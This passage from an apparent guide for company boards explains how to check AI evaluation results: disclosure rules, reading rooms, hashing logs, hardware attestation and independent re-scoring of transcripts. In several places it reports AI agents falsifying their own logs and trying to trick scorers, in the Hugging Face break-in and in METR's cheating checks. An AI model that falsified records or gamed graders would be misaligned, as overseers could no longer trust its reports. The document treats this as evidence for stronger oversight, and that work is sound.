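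The FDA had an accurate picture of the trials even while the journals were giving doctors a distorted one. To get a drug approved, companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the agency, which also receives each trial's plan before the trial starts. A company therefore can't drop a trial or change what it measures without the FDA being able to tell. Other readers couldn't require companies to give them this information. The FDA reviews that Turner and colleagues used contain results for each trial, not each patient, so in this case a complete set of summaries was enough to expose the distortion. The newer reviews were on the FDA's public website, where anyone could have looked up the missing trials, but a doctor who searched only the journals would not have found them.

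A legal duty to disclose to everyone has worked less well. The 2007 law gives most sponsors of covered trials a year after completion to post results on the website ClinicalTrials.gov. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% on time and 63.8% overall. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and compliance hadn't improved since July 2018. The researchers blamed weak enforcement. According to a public tracker cited by Turner and colleagues, the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

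Many trial results were still missing in 2026. The FDA (2026) announced that on 30 March it had sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results, asking them to comply voluntarily. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that 29.6% of the studies past their deadline had no posted results, not counting the earliest drug trials and small device studies. This is lower than the 36% missing in 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable because, as the law firm King & Spalding (2026) points out, the FDA didn't disclose which period it had examined.

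The two duties differ mainly in what happens to a company that ignores them. The FDA doesn't approve a drug without complete trial results, but a sponsor that fails to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov usually gets only a reminder. A board that decides on releases can enforce disclosure as the FDA does, by refusing to consider a model until it has the complete results.

The comparison has limits. A drug trial takes months and involves hundreds of patients and many clinics, so it is hard to hide from a regulator. A developer can run an AI evaluation overnight without outsiders noticing. The FDA also employs statisticians and doctors to read what it receives, while a board would have to appoint someone to do this.

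### Reasons to withhold, and partial remedies

Many AI evaluations cannot be published in full. In the running example, the 60 transcripts of successful attempts amount to working instructions for crimes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the AAIMES Network, the group of governments that issued the guidance on keeping logs, warns that publishing full details of tests that try to get round safeguards would give attackers a step-by-step guide.

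The post proposes different levels of detail for three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and the developer. A company's board is part of the developer, so the risks of public disclosure don't justify withholding scores from it. The danger is mostly in the text of the transcripts. A file that gives a score for each attempt and identifies tasks only by number contains no instructions, so a developer could often publish it even when the transcripts have to stay secret.

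For the transcripts, the usual remedy is a controlled reading room, where approved outsiders read the material on the developer's or evaluator's premises and take no copies away. METR and Redwood Research used roughly this approach for the Hugging Face break-in. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers show sensitive details left out of public reports to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Readers of the statement still have to trust the third party's judgement and the developer's choice of what to show it. The board should at least ask how many files are in the reading room and compare that number with the register.

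Reading rooms also help protect trade secrets, such as a model's raw reasoning, because visitors can rely on material without publishing it. Personal data is a problem mainly when a test uses real work or conversations. Kirgis and colleagues suggest both anonymising transcripts and restricting access to them. A long conversation about someone's job or illness can identify them even after names are removed, so anonymised files may still have to be kept in a reading room.

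Publishing an evaluation's tasks and answers can also cause contamination, where they end up in the training data of the next model, which may then score well from memory. Some evaluators put a "canary string" in the published files, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers filter the files out and helps others detect whether they did. The filtering works only if developers look for the string. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to hold back a large part of each test, because a developer can use the published part to generate similar questions for training.

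A sealed deposit lets an evaluator keep its tasks secret now while allowing others to check them later. The evaluator leaves the complete file with a third party, such as a notary or a government institute, under a contract that lets the third party open it only if a regulator asks, the developer disputes a figure, or the evaluator has retired the test. The deposit protects the file from later loss or editing, but it doesn't show that the file was complete when deposited, so somebody should count the transcripts before sealing it. The developer shouldn't be able to decide alone whether the conditions for opening the file have been met.

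Even readers with full access can have more data than they can read. The leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One person reading full-time at an ordinary speed would need about 60 years to read them, though much of the text probably repeats. AI readers can search the whole file, and people can roughly check their work by reading a random sample. Someone who reads 60 randomly chosen transcripts from a large file and finds no cheating can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 5% of them. A sample that small is likely to miss rare behaviour, so a checker looking for a single catastrophic action needs to search everything and should accept many false alarms.

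Finally, the records may be false. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, AI agents falsified parts of some of their own logs. The best protection is to have a system that the agent can't reach record every request to the model and every answer it returns. An auditor can then compare this record with the agent's own log. But people at the developer or evaluator can reach this system and could alter its records after the test.

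### Fixing a file's content with a hash

A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, makes later changes to the file detectable. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The code doesn't reveal the text of a long transcript, so an evaluator can publish it on the day of the test and keep the transcript secret.

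For the running example, the procedure could be:

1. When a run ends, the evaluator computes a hash for each transcript and lists it beside the attempt number, model version, test condition and score.
2. It computes one more hash, for the whole list, and sends that code to the board's secretary and the developer the same day. It could also publish it.
3. Anyone who later receives the list and some of the transcripts computes the hashes again and compares them.

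Hashing each transcript separately lets readers verify what remains after a redaction. If the evaluator made one hash for the whole file, removing one dangerous passage would change the hash, and readers couldn't tell a small cut from a rewritten file. With 400 separate hashes, the developer can withhold three transcripts, and a reader can confirm that the other 397 are unchanged and that exactly three are missing. A cleared reader can check those three in the reading room.

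Hashing alone may not hide a short entry. If the evaluator hashed only the sentence "The model solved 30 of 50 tasks", anyone could compute the hashes for all 51 possible results and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the evaluator keeps the number secret until it reveals the result.

The evaluator can also link the entries in a run register by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. Deleting run no. 2 would then break the link to run no. 3. A dishonest record-keeper could recompute every later hash, but the last one would no longer match the hash that the board's secretary already had.

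A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash. It doesn't prove that the content was true at that time, because a log that an agent falsified during the test also gets a valid hash. It also doesn't prove that no other files exist. A developer could test ten versions, hash all ten files and hand over only the most flattering one, unless every hash had to reach the board's secretary as soon as its run ended. Someone could also run a test without hashing the results.

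### Hardware that attests which test was run

Secure hardware can also show that a particular test program produced a particular result. Some server processors and AI chips can run software in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware computes the test program's hash as the program loads. The program then computes the hash of the model file, runs the test and records the result. The chip signs a statement of all this with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. In effect, the statement certifies that the program with the first hash tested the model with the second hash and got, for example, 30 out of 50.

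In a process called attestation, a reader uses the manufacturer's public key to check that the signature is genuine, and compares the program's hash with that of the test the evaluator approved. The two sides needn't show each other their secrets, because the developer can encrypt its model and the evaluator can encrypt its tasks, so that only the protected area can decrypt either. This reduces both the risk to trade secrets and the risk of contamination.

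The signed statement still leaves a good deal unproved:

- It doesn't establish that the test is any good. Somebody has to read the program, because a chip will just as readily attest a grader that marks every answer as a failure.
- It identifies a model file, but customers might get a different one. To connect the two, the systems that serve customers would have to attest which file they use as well.
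- It covers only what happens inside the protected area. An agent that browses the web or attacks a simulated network depends on other machines, and someone could tamper with those.
- It relies on the manufacturer and the chip. Researchers have extracted secret keys from several such designs, in some cases by tampering with the hardware, and a developer that runs the test in its own data centre has physical access to the machines.

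Attestation doesn't reveal unreported runs either. In the running example, management could present a flawless signed statement that 8 of 200 attempts succeeded with safeguards on, and the board would still not have the result its limit refers to.

An evaluator can start hashing with its next test, since the software is free and the calculation takes seconds. Attested hardware takes specialist engineering, and a large model must run across many chips, all of which need protection. For now, attested hardware is worth using mainly when a developer won't let its model leave its premises and an evaluator won't let the developer see its tasks. If both are willing to share a reading room, the board will usually learn more by sending someone competent to read the transcripts.

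## Having the data re-analysed independently

If the hashes match, a board knows that nobody has altered the evaluator's records since the test, but not whether the evaluator scored the attempts and calculated the results correctly. To check that, the board needs a re-analysis, in which someone who didn't do the original work rescores the existing raw data or redoes the calculations from it. A re-run, which repeats the test itself, is slower and requires access to the model.

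### The procedure

1. The board's committee chooses the second analyst and pays a fixed fee from a budget that management doesn't control. Management may object to a candidate only on security grounds and in writing.
2. The analyst recomputes the headline figure from the per-attempt scores, without using the first evaluator's code.
3. The analyst re-scores a random sample of transcripts without seeing the original scores.
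4. The analyst lists the choices on which competent people could differ, before calculating anything, and then works out the result under each.
5. The analyst re-runs a small part of the test on the same version of the model.
6. The analyst sends the findings to the committee and to management on the same day, with the first evaluator's reply attached.

Recomputing the results takes the least effort of any step. In the running example, the analyst needs only minutes to count 60 successes in 200 attempts with safeguards off and 30 tasks solved out of 50. This catches arithmetic errors and mislabelled files, but if the evaluator scored an attempt wrongly, the new calculation will repeat the error.

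A small re-run can detect gross errors. Suppose the analyst repeats 10 randomly chosen tasks, with four attempts at each. About 12 of the 40 attempts should succeed with safeguards off, and only one or two with safeguards on. If the developer had mixed up the two versions, the analyst would notice. But 40 attempts are too few to tell a true success rate of 30% from one of 40%.

An analyst who doesn't have time for every step has to decide what to check first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French government's AI evaluation institute, which recommends starting with the results that would change the next step. Here that is the number of tasks solved, because the board's limit refers to tasks.

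### Re-scoring 40 of the 140 failures

Of the 200 attempts with safeguards off, the evaluator's automated grader marked 140 as failures. The second analyst picks 40 of these at random, reads the transcripts and finds that 6 were successes. Perhaps the model did the task but gave its answer in a format the grader didn't recognise.

The corrected success rate follows in three lines:

- Share of the re-read failures that were really successes: 6 ÷ 40 = 15%
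- Estimated successes among all 140 failures: 15% × 140 = 21
- Corrected success rate: (60 + 21) ÷ 200 = 40.5%, up from 30%

The 21 is an estimate, because the analyst hasn't read the other 100 transcripts. A random 40 would rarely include as many as 6 hidden successes if the 140 failures contained fewer than about 10, or as few as 6 if they contained more than about 39. So the true total is probably between 70 and 99 successes, which gives a 95% range for the success rate of roughly 35% to 50%, above the original 30%.

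Reading more transcripts narrows the range. If the analyst had read 20 and found 3 successes, the estimate would be the same but the range would be about 33% to 56%. With 12 successes in 80, it would be about 37% to 45%. None of these ranges accounts for chance variation in the test itself, since the same model might do somewhat better or worse if it took the test again.

The sample has to be random. An analyst who reads only suspicious-looking transcripts will find more errors per hour, which is useful, but can't extrapolate from them to all 140 failures. The analyst should also mix in some of the 60 successes, because a grader can be too generous as well as too strict, and because the mix keeps anyone reading the transcripts from knowing which answer to expect. If a tenth of those successes turned out to be failures, the corrected total would drop from 81 to 75, or 37.5%.

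The 40.5% still can't be compared directly with the board's limit, which applies to the number of tasks solved. A hidden success changes that number only if it belongs to one of the 20 tasks that the model seemed never to solve. Those tasks account for 80 of the 140 failures. The analyst can determine whether the model solved any of them by reading those 80 transcripts, moving on to the next task as soon as one success turns up. False successes could also lower the count. The per-attempt scores showed that the model had solved 12 tasks only once in four attempts. If 5 of those 12 successes were false, the count would fall to 25 of 50, which is no longer above the limit. Because the count is so close to the limit, the board would learn more from a check of those 12 transcripts than from a check of 12 others chosen at random.

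### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, is a well-known counterpart to the invented grader that rejects correct answers. The model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests decide whether it works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software developers had screened the problems for unfair tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix.

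The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, since OpenAI looked only at problems that models often failed. The 82 problems are about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum. Tests that let wrong answers pass would mostly show up among the problems that models solved, which the audit didn't cover. Although OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate, it was a developer judging a benchmark that ranked its own models.

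More worryingly for a board, the developers who screened the problems in 2024 had passed these 82. Faults like these make a model look worse at coding than it is, which gives its developer a reason to investigate. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the same faults would make the model look safer than it is, and its developer would have much less reason to investigate.

### How METR corrected its time horizons

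METR's time horizons show how a mistake can sit in the calculation even when every score is right. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length. The formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a skilled human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, which is roughly what METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, the model has an 82% chance on a one-hour task.

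Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on steep curves, a common statistical technique called regularization. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the penalty was a mistake and made every curve slightly too flat. Few tasks were long enough to make strong models fail, so their flatter curves dropped to 50% at longer task lengths, which overstated their horizons. Weak models' horizons tended to come out too low. When METR removed the effect of the penalty on 3 March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

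The case shows that a widely quoted figure from an evaluator that publishes its methods could be a fifth too high. It can't show that outsiders catch errors when they have the data, because METR doesn't say in its account who noticed the mistake. Outsiders did have the opportunity, since METR had already published the data behind the horizons by January, when its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current set of tasks. METR has put its analysis code online too. It also lists the correction in the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so anyone who used the old values can find out that they changed.

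After the correction, METR tested other choices in its method. This is step 4 of the procedure, except that METR did it to its own work. The table gives some of the results for Opus 4.6, which was the strongest model at the time and the most sensitive to such choices.

| How METR calculated | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| No task counts as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
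| Every task shorter than 15 minutes counts as solved | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for likely errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Only private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the third row, giving the model credit for more successes surprisingly shortens its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and without them the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

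A sceptical director would ask about the result for private tasks, since a model may have seen public tasks in training. Most of the drop came from five public tasks in machine learning research, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised these five. If that is right, leaving them out removes evidence of a real skill. An analyst has to report both figures and explain why they differ.

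All the variations in the table lower the estimate. METR says they mostly stay within its published margin of error, which is very wide. That is reassuring about METR's honesty, but a board that had seen only the figure "12 hours" would not have guessed that nearly every reasonable alternative was lower.

### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The first step in the procedure, which stops the party under scrutiny from choosing or paying the analyst, has the strongest evidence. That evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, in western India.

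Factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tried another arrangement with the regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups and followed them for two years. One group carried on as before. For the other, they changed several things together:

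- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random share of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors partly according to how accurate their readings were.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit.

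Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from weeding out dishonest firms. There is rarely evidence that better reporting changes the behaviour being reported, but here the plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

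The researchers tested these measures as a bundle, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Repeat measurements alone might have kept auditors honest, or auditors might have ignored them if the factories had still been paying. A board that adopts only the cheapest part, such as paying the evaluator from a separate budget while management still picks the firm, can't assume it would get the same 80% effect.

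The result applies in part to AI. In both settings the party under test chooses and pays the tester, and a limit separates good results from bad ones. But the regulator in Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a pool of auditors it could assign to them at random. A board may find only two or three firms able to test a model for biological risk, and if all of them hope for work from the same developer, choosing among them at random achieves little. Measuring particulates is also more routine than judging whether a transcript shows a successful attack. And the plants cut their pollution knowing that a regulator could punish them, so a board that never acts on a bad result shouldn't expect the developer to change.

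The repeat measurements are the easiest part to copy. The board can announce before testing starts that a second analyst will re-score a random sample of transcripts. The evaluator then has a reason to be careful with all of them, because the analyst may read any one. For the other parts of the problem, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

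### What happened when medicine required a second analysis

In 2005 the American medical journal *JAMA* began to require an independent analysis by an academic statistician for industry-funded trials if only company employees had analysed the data. Wager, Mhaskar, Warburton and colleagues compared the three years before and after the rule in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis* (2010). They found that the share of industry-funded trials fell in *JAMA*, with no comparable fall in two competing journals, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

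The most likely explanation is that some companies sent their trials elsewhere, perhaps because they feared what a second analyst would find or just wanted to avoid the cost and delay. The study can't separate these motives, and it didn't measure whether the trials *JAMA* published were more accurate. A developer's management can't take a release decision to another board the way a drug company can take a trial to another journal. Regulators are in a position closer to *JAMA*'s, because a developer may be able to release a model first in a country with weaker requirements.

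Two other studies of what re-analysts find seem at first to disagree. In *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (2014), Ebrahim and colleagues searched the medical literature and found 37 published re-analyses. Thirteen (35%) came to a different interpretation from the original article, usually about which patients to treat. Naudet and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat the main analysis of 37 trials from *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two journals that require researchers to share their data. They could get usable data for 17 trials and reproduced the main results of 14 in full. Of the other three articles, two contained errors that didn't change the conclusion, and one didn't explain its methods well enough for anyone to repeat them.

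Naudet's team followed the original plan and checked whether it led to the published number, as in step 2 of the procedure. But most of the re-analyses that Ebrahim's team found had used other statistical methods or defined the outcome differently, as in step 4. So a board should expect recomputing to confirm the headline figure most of the time, and should look more closely at what happens when the analyst changes a disputed choice.

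The 35% is probably too high as a forecast for any single case, since a re-analysis that agrees with the original is dull and hard to publish. The same study also found that only 5 of the 37 re-analyses were independent, meaning that no member of the original team took part. Naudet's team couldn't obtain the data for 20 of its 37 trials, although the journals had a policy of sharing. A board should have the files before it hires an analyst.

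### Competent analysts disagree

A developer can object that a second analysis merely gives the board two numbers instead of one. People analysing METR's public data have already reached different results in several cases.

Some independent re-analyses have changed the original results only slightly. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, guyko81's self-published refit of METR's results for 18 models, replaced METR's curve with a method that assumes only that longer tasks are no easier than shorter ones. The 50% time horizon then doubled every 130 days, compared with 121 days under METR's type of curve. Both methods support the same conclusion about whether AI agents are improving quickly.

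Others were large. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different growth curves to the same data. All four matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The analyst also looked at the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five, and showed that the term can mean two things. For one recent model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, a METR researcher listed these values in reply:

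| What the number means | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| The analyst's figure for a task of average difficulty for its length | About 110 minutes |
| METR's own figure | 42 minutes |
| The analyst's figure for a task picked at random from those of that length | About 5 minutes |

Tasks that take a person an hour vary enormously in how hard they are for an AI model. The three figures differ because they were calculated using different ways of handling that variation, not because anyone made an arithmetical error. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model, and his values for recent AI models were about twice METR's. He suspected that his figures differed from the analyst's because the analyst had included tasks whose human times were only guesses.

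The exchange was useful because both sides replied to each other. The analyst first wrote that METR's figure was of the first type. METR's researchers answered that it was closer to the last, and the analyst agreed that he or she had been wrong. The statistician first wrote that his values were half of METR's, when they were double, and another reader caught the error. If the board had received only the first version of either document, it would have been misinformed. This is why the first evaluator's reply is attached in step 6.

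The board needs the two analysts to write down together which choice accounts for the difference between their numbers, and whether the result is above the limit either way. They don't have to agree on a number. In the example, 30 tasks and 36 tasks lead to the same decision. But if one analyst discards the tasks whose answers the model found online, the decision may depend on whether looking up an answer counts. The directors can settle that without statistics, by considering that a criminal can look things up too.

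### Errors that a second analyst inherits

A re-analysis can't correct mistakes made in producing the data. METR's horizons depend on how long people take to do each task, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could easily take a person two.

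Even the measured times involve judgement. METR (2026) notes that different conventions could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Its testers were skilled professionals, but the best engineers at AI companies would be faster. METR also left out people who gave up, often for reasons unrelated to the task, although counting their hours would have made the tasks look longer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says the times come from an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. An outsider with METR's files could apply another formula to these times, but would have to hire new people to check the times themselves.

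David Rein, one of the researchers behind the horizons, said in The Transcript Desk's interview *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* that the error bars from the data are almost always "a tiny fraction of the actual uncertainty". His colleague Beth Barnes thought that nearly all the rest comes from how well a model's test results carry over to the real world. Directors who see two analysts agree on "30 of 50 tasks" may feel surer than they should that the 50 tasks resemble what a criminal would try.

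Missing runs are a more ordinary problem. If the developer withheld the second evaluator's result of 33 tasks, the re-analyst will confirm the result of 30 and never learn about the other. The re-analyst therefore has to first check the files against the run register.

### When the model has changed or nobody can do the work

A second analyst can re-analyse old logs for as long as the logs exist, but re-running the evaluation requires the version of the model that was tested, which the developer may since have updated or retired. The contract can require the developer to keep that version available, with the same settings and safeguards, until the committee has received the second analyst's report.

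An independent re-analysis can be fairly quick. METR makes about 1,000 attempts to measure one model's horizon. In theory this takes about a day, but in practice it takes at least one or two weeks because of breakdowns, faulty tasks and checks for cheating. Forty attempts should take much less time, provided the first evaluator hands over a working copy of the test. One person can re-read 40 transcripts in half a week, at half an hour each.

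Finding that person is harder. Judging whether a model has given real help with a pathogen takes training in biology and permission to see the material, and developers are competing for the same people. A board can save the biologist's time by dividing the work. Any competent statistician can do steps 2 and 4 from a file of scores with no dangerous text in it, and the biologist reads only the transcripts from the biology tasks. The statistician doesn't have to know much about AI. For example, the analyst on LessWrong used a method from educational testing, which treats the tasks as exam questions and the models as pupils.

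Brundage and colleagues propose two longer-term measures, neither of which will help a board that has to decide next month. The first is a programme to accredit auditors and a body to supervise them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The second is to have someone other than the auditors check the quality of finished audits and publish the results.

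### Using AI to read the transcripts

AI systems already do part of this reading. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to flag attempts in which a model may have cheated. Several people then check the flagged attempts and decide on the score.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research handled their AI readers' unreliability in ways that an analyst can copy. Their classifier was particularly bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. They also described some of their results as estimates from a small random sample, such as the finding that in 9 of 30 transcripts the agent had at some point received work that came down from one particular coordinating agent.

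The choice of AI reader also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models OpenAI was testing when the break-in happened, so an investigator who used Sol to read those logs would have been using a model to assess the conduct of its own copies. It might excuse them or miss the same things they missed. Using another developer's model reduces this risk, but may be impossible if the logs can't leave the company. At a minimum, the analyst should name the AI reader and its supplier in the report.

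An AI reader that misses some successes can still save a lot of time, as long as people measure what it misses. Suppose that in the example it goes through all 140 failures and flags 30 as possible successes. People read those 30 and confirm 18. They also read a random 40 of the 110 it didn't flag and find one more success. At that rate, the 110 would contain about 3 successes, making 21 in all, the same total as before. People have read 70 transcripts instead of 140, and the range is narrower, at roughly 40% to 45%, because they have confirmed most of the hidden successes directly.

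Without the 40 unflagged transcripts, the analyst would know only that there were at least 18 hidden successes. In its published description of its routine for time horizons, METR says that people check the flagged attempts but doesn't mention checking a random sample of the others, which would take little extra work.

### Stating how much a check supports

"Independently verified" can mean anything from a few hours checking a spreadsheet to months of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how thorough a check was. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions.

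The paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level of practice in January 2026 and recommends it as a starting point for all the most capable models. It recommends AAL-2, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

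The re-analysis in the running example would be near the bottom of this scale, however carefully the analyst did it, because it covers only one model and uses logs from the developer's systems. It can show the directors that the evaluator undercounted successes, but it can't rule out a second set of logs. Using levels may also tempt management to report "AAL-1 achieved" as if it were a pass mark. The level describes how thorough the assessment was, and a model can fail its limit at any level.

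Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For the example, the analyst's statement to the committee could read:

> "We recalculated the result from logs the company supplied, re-read 40 of the 140 failed attempts and re-ran 10 tasks. The model solved at least 30 of 50 tasks with safeguards off, which is above your limit. The success rate per attempt is about 40% (range 35% to 50%), not 30%. We compared the logs with the run register but could not rule out unregistered runs. This statement applies to the version we tested and lapses if the company retrains the model."
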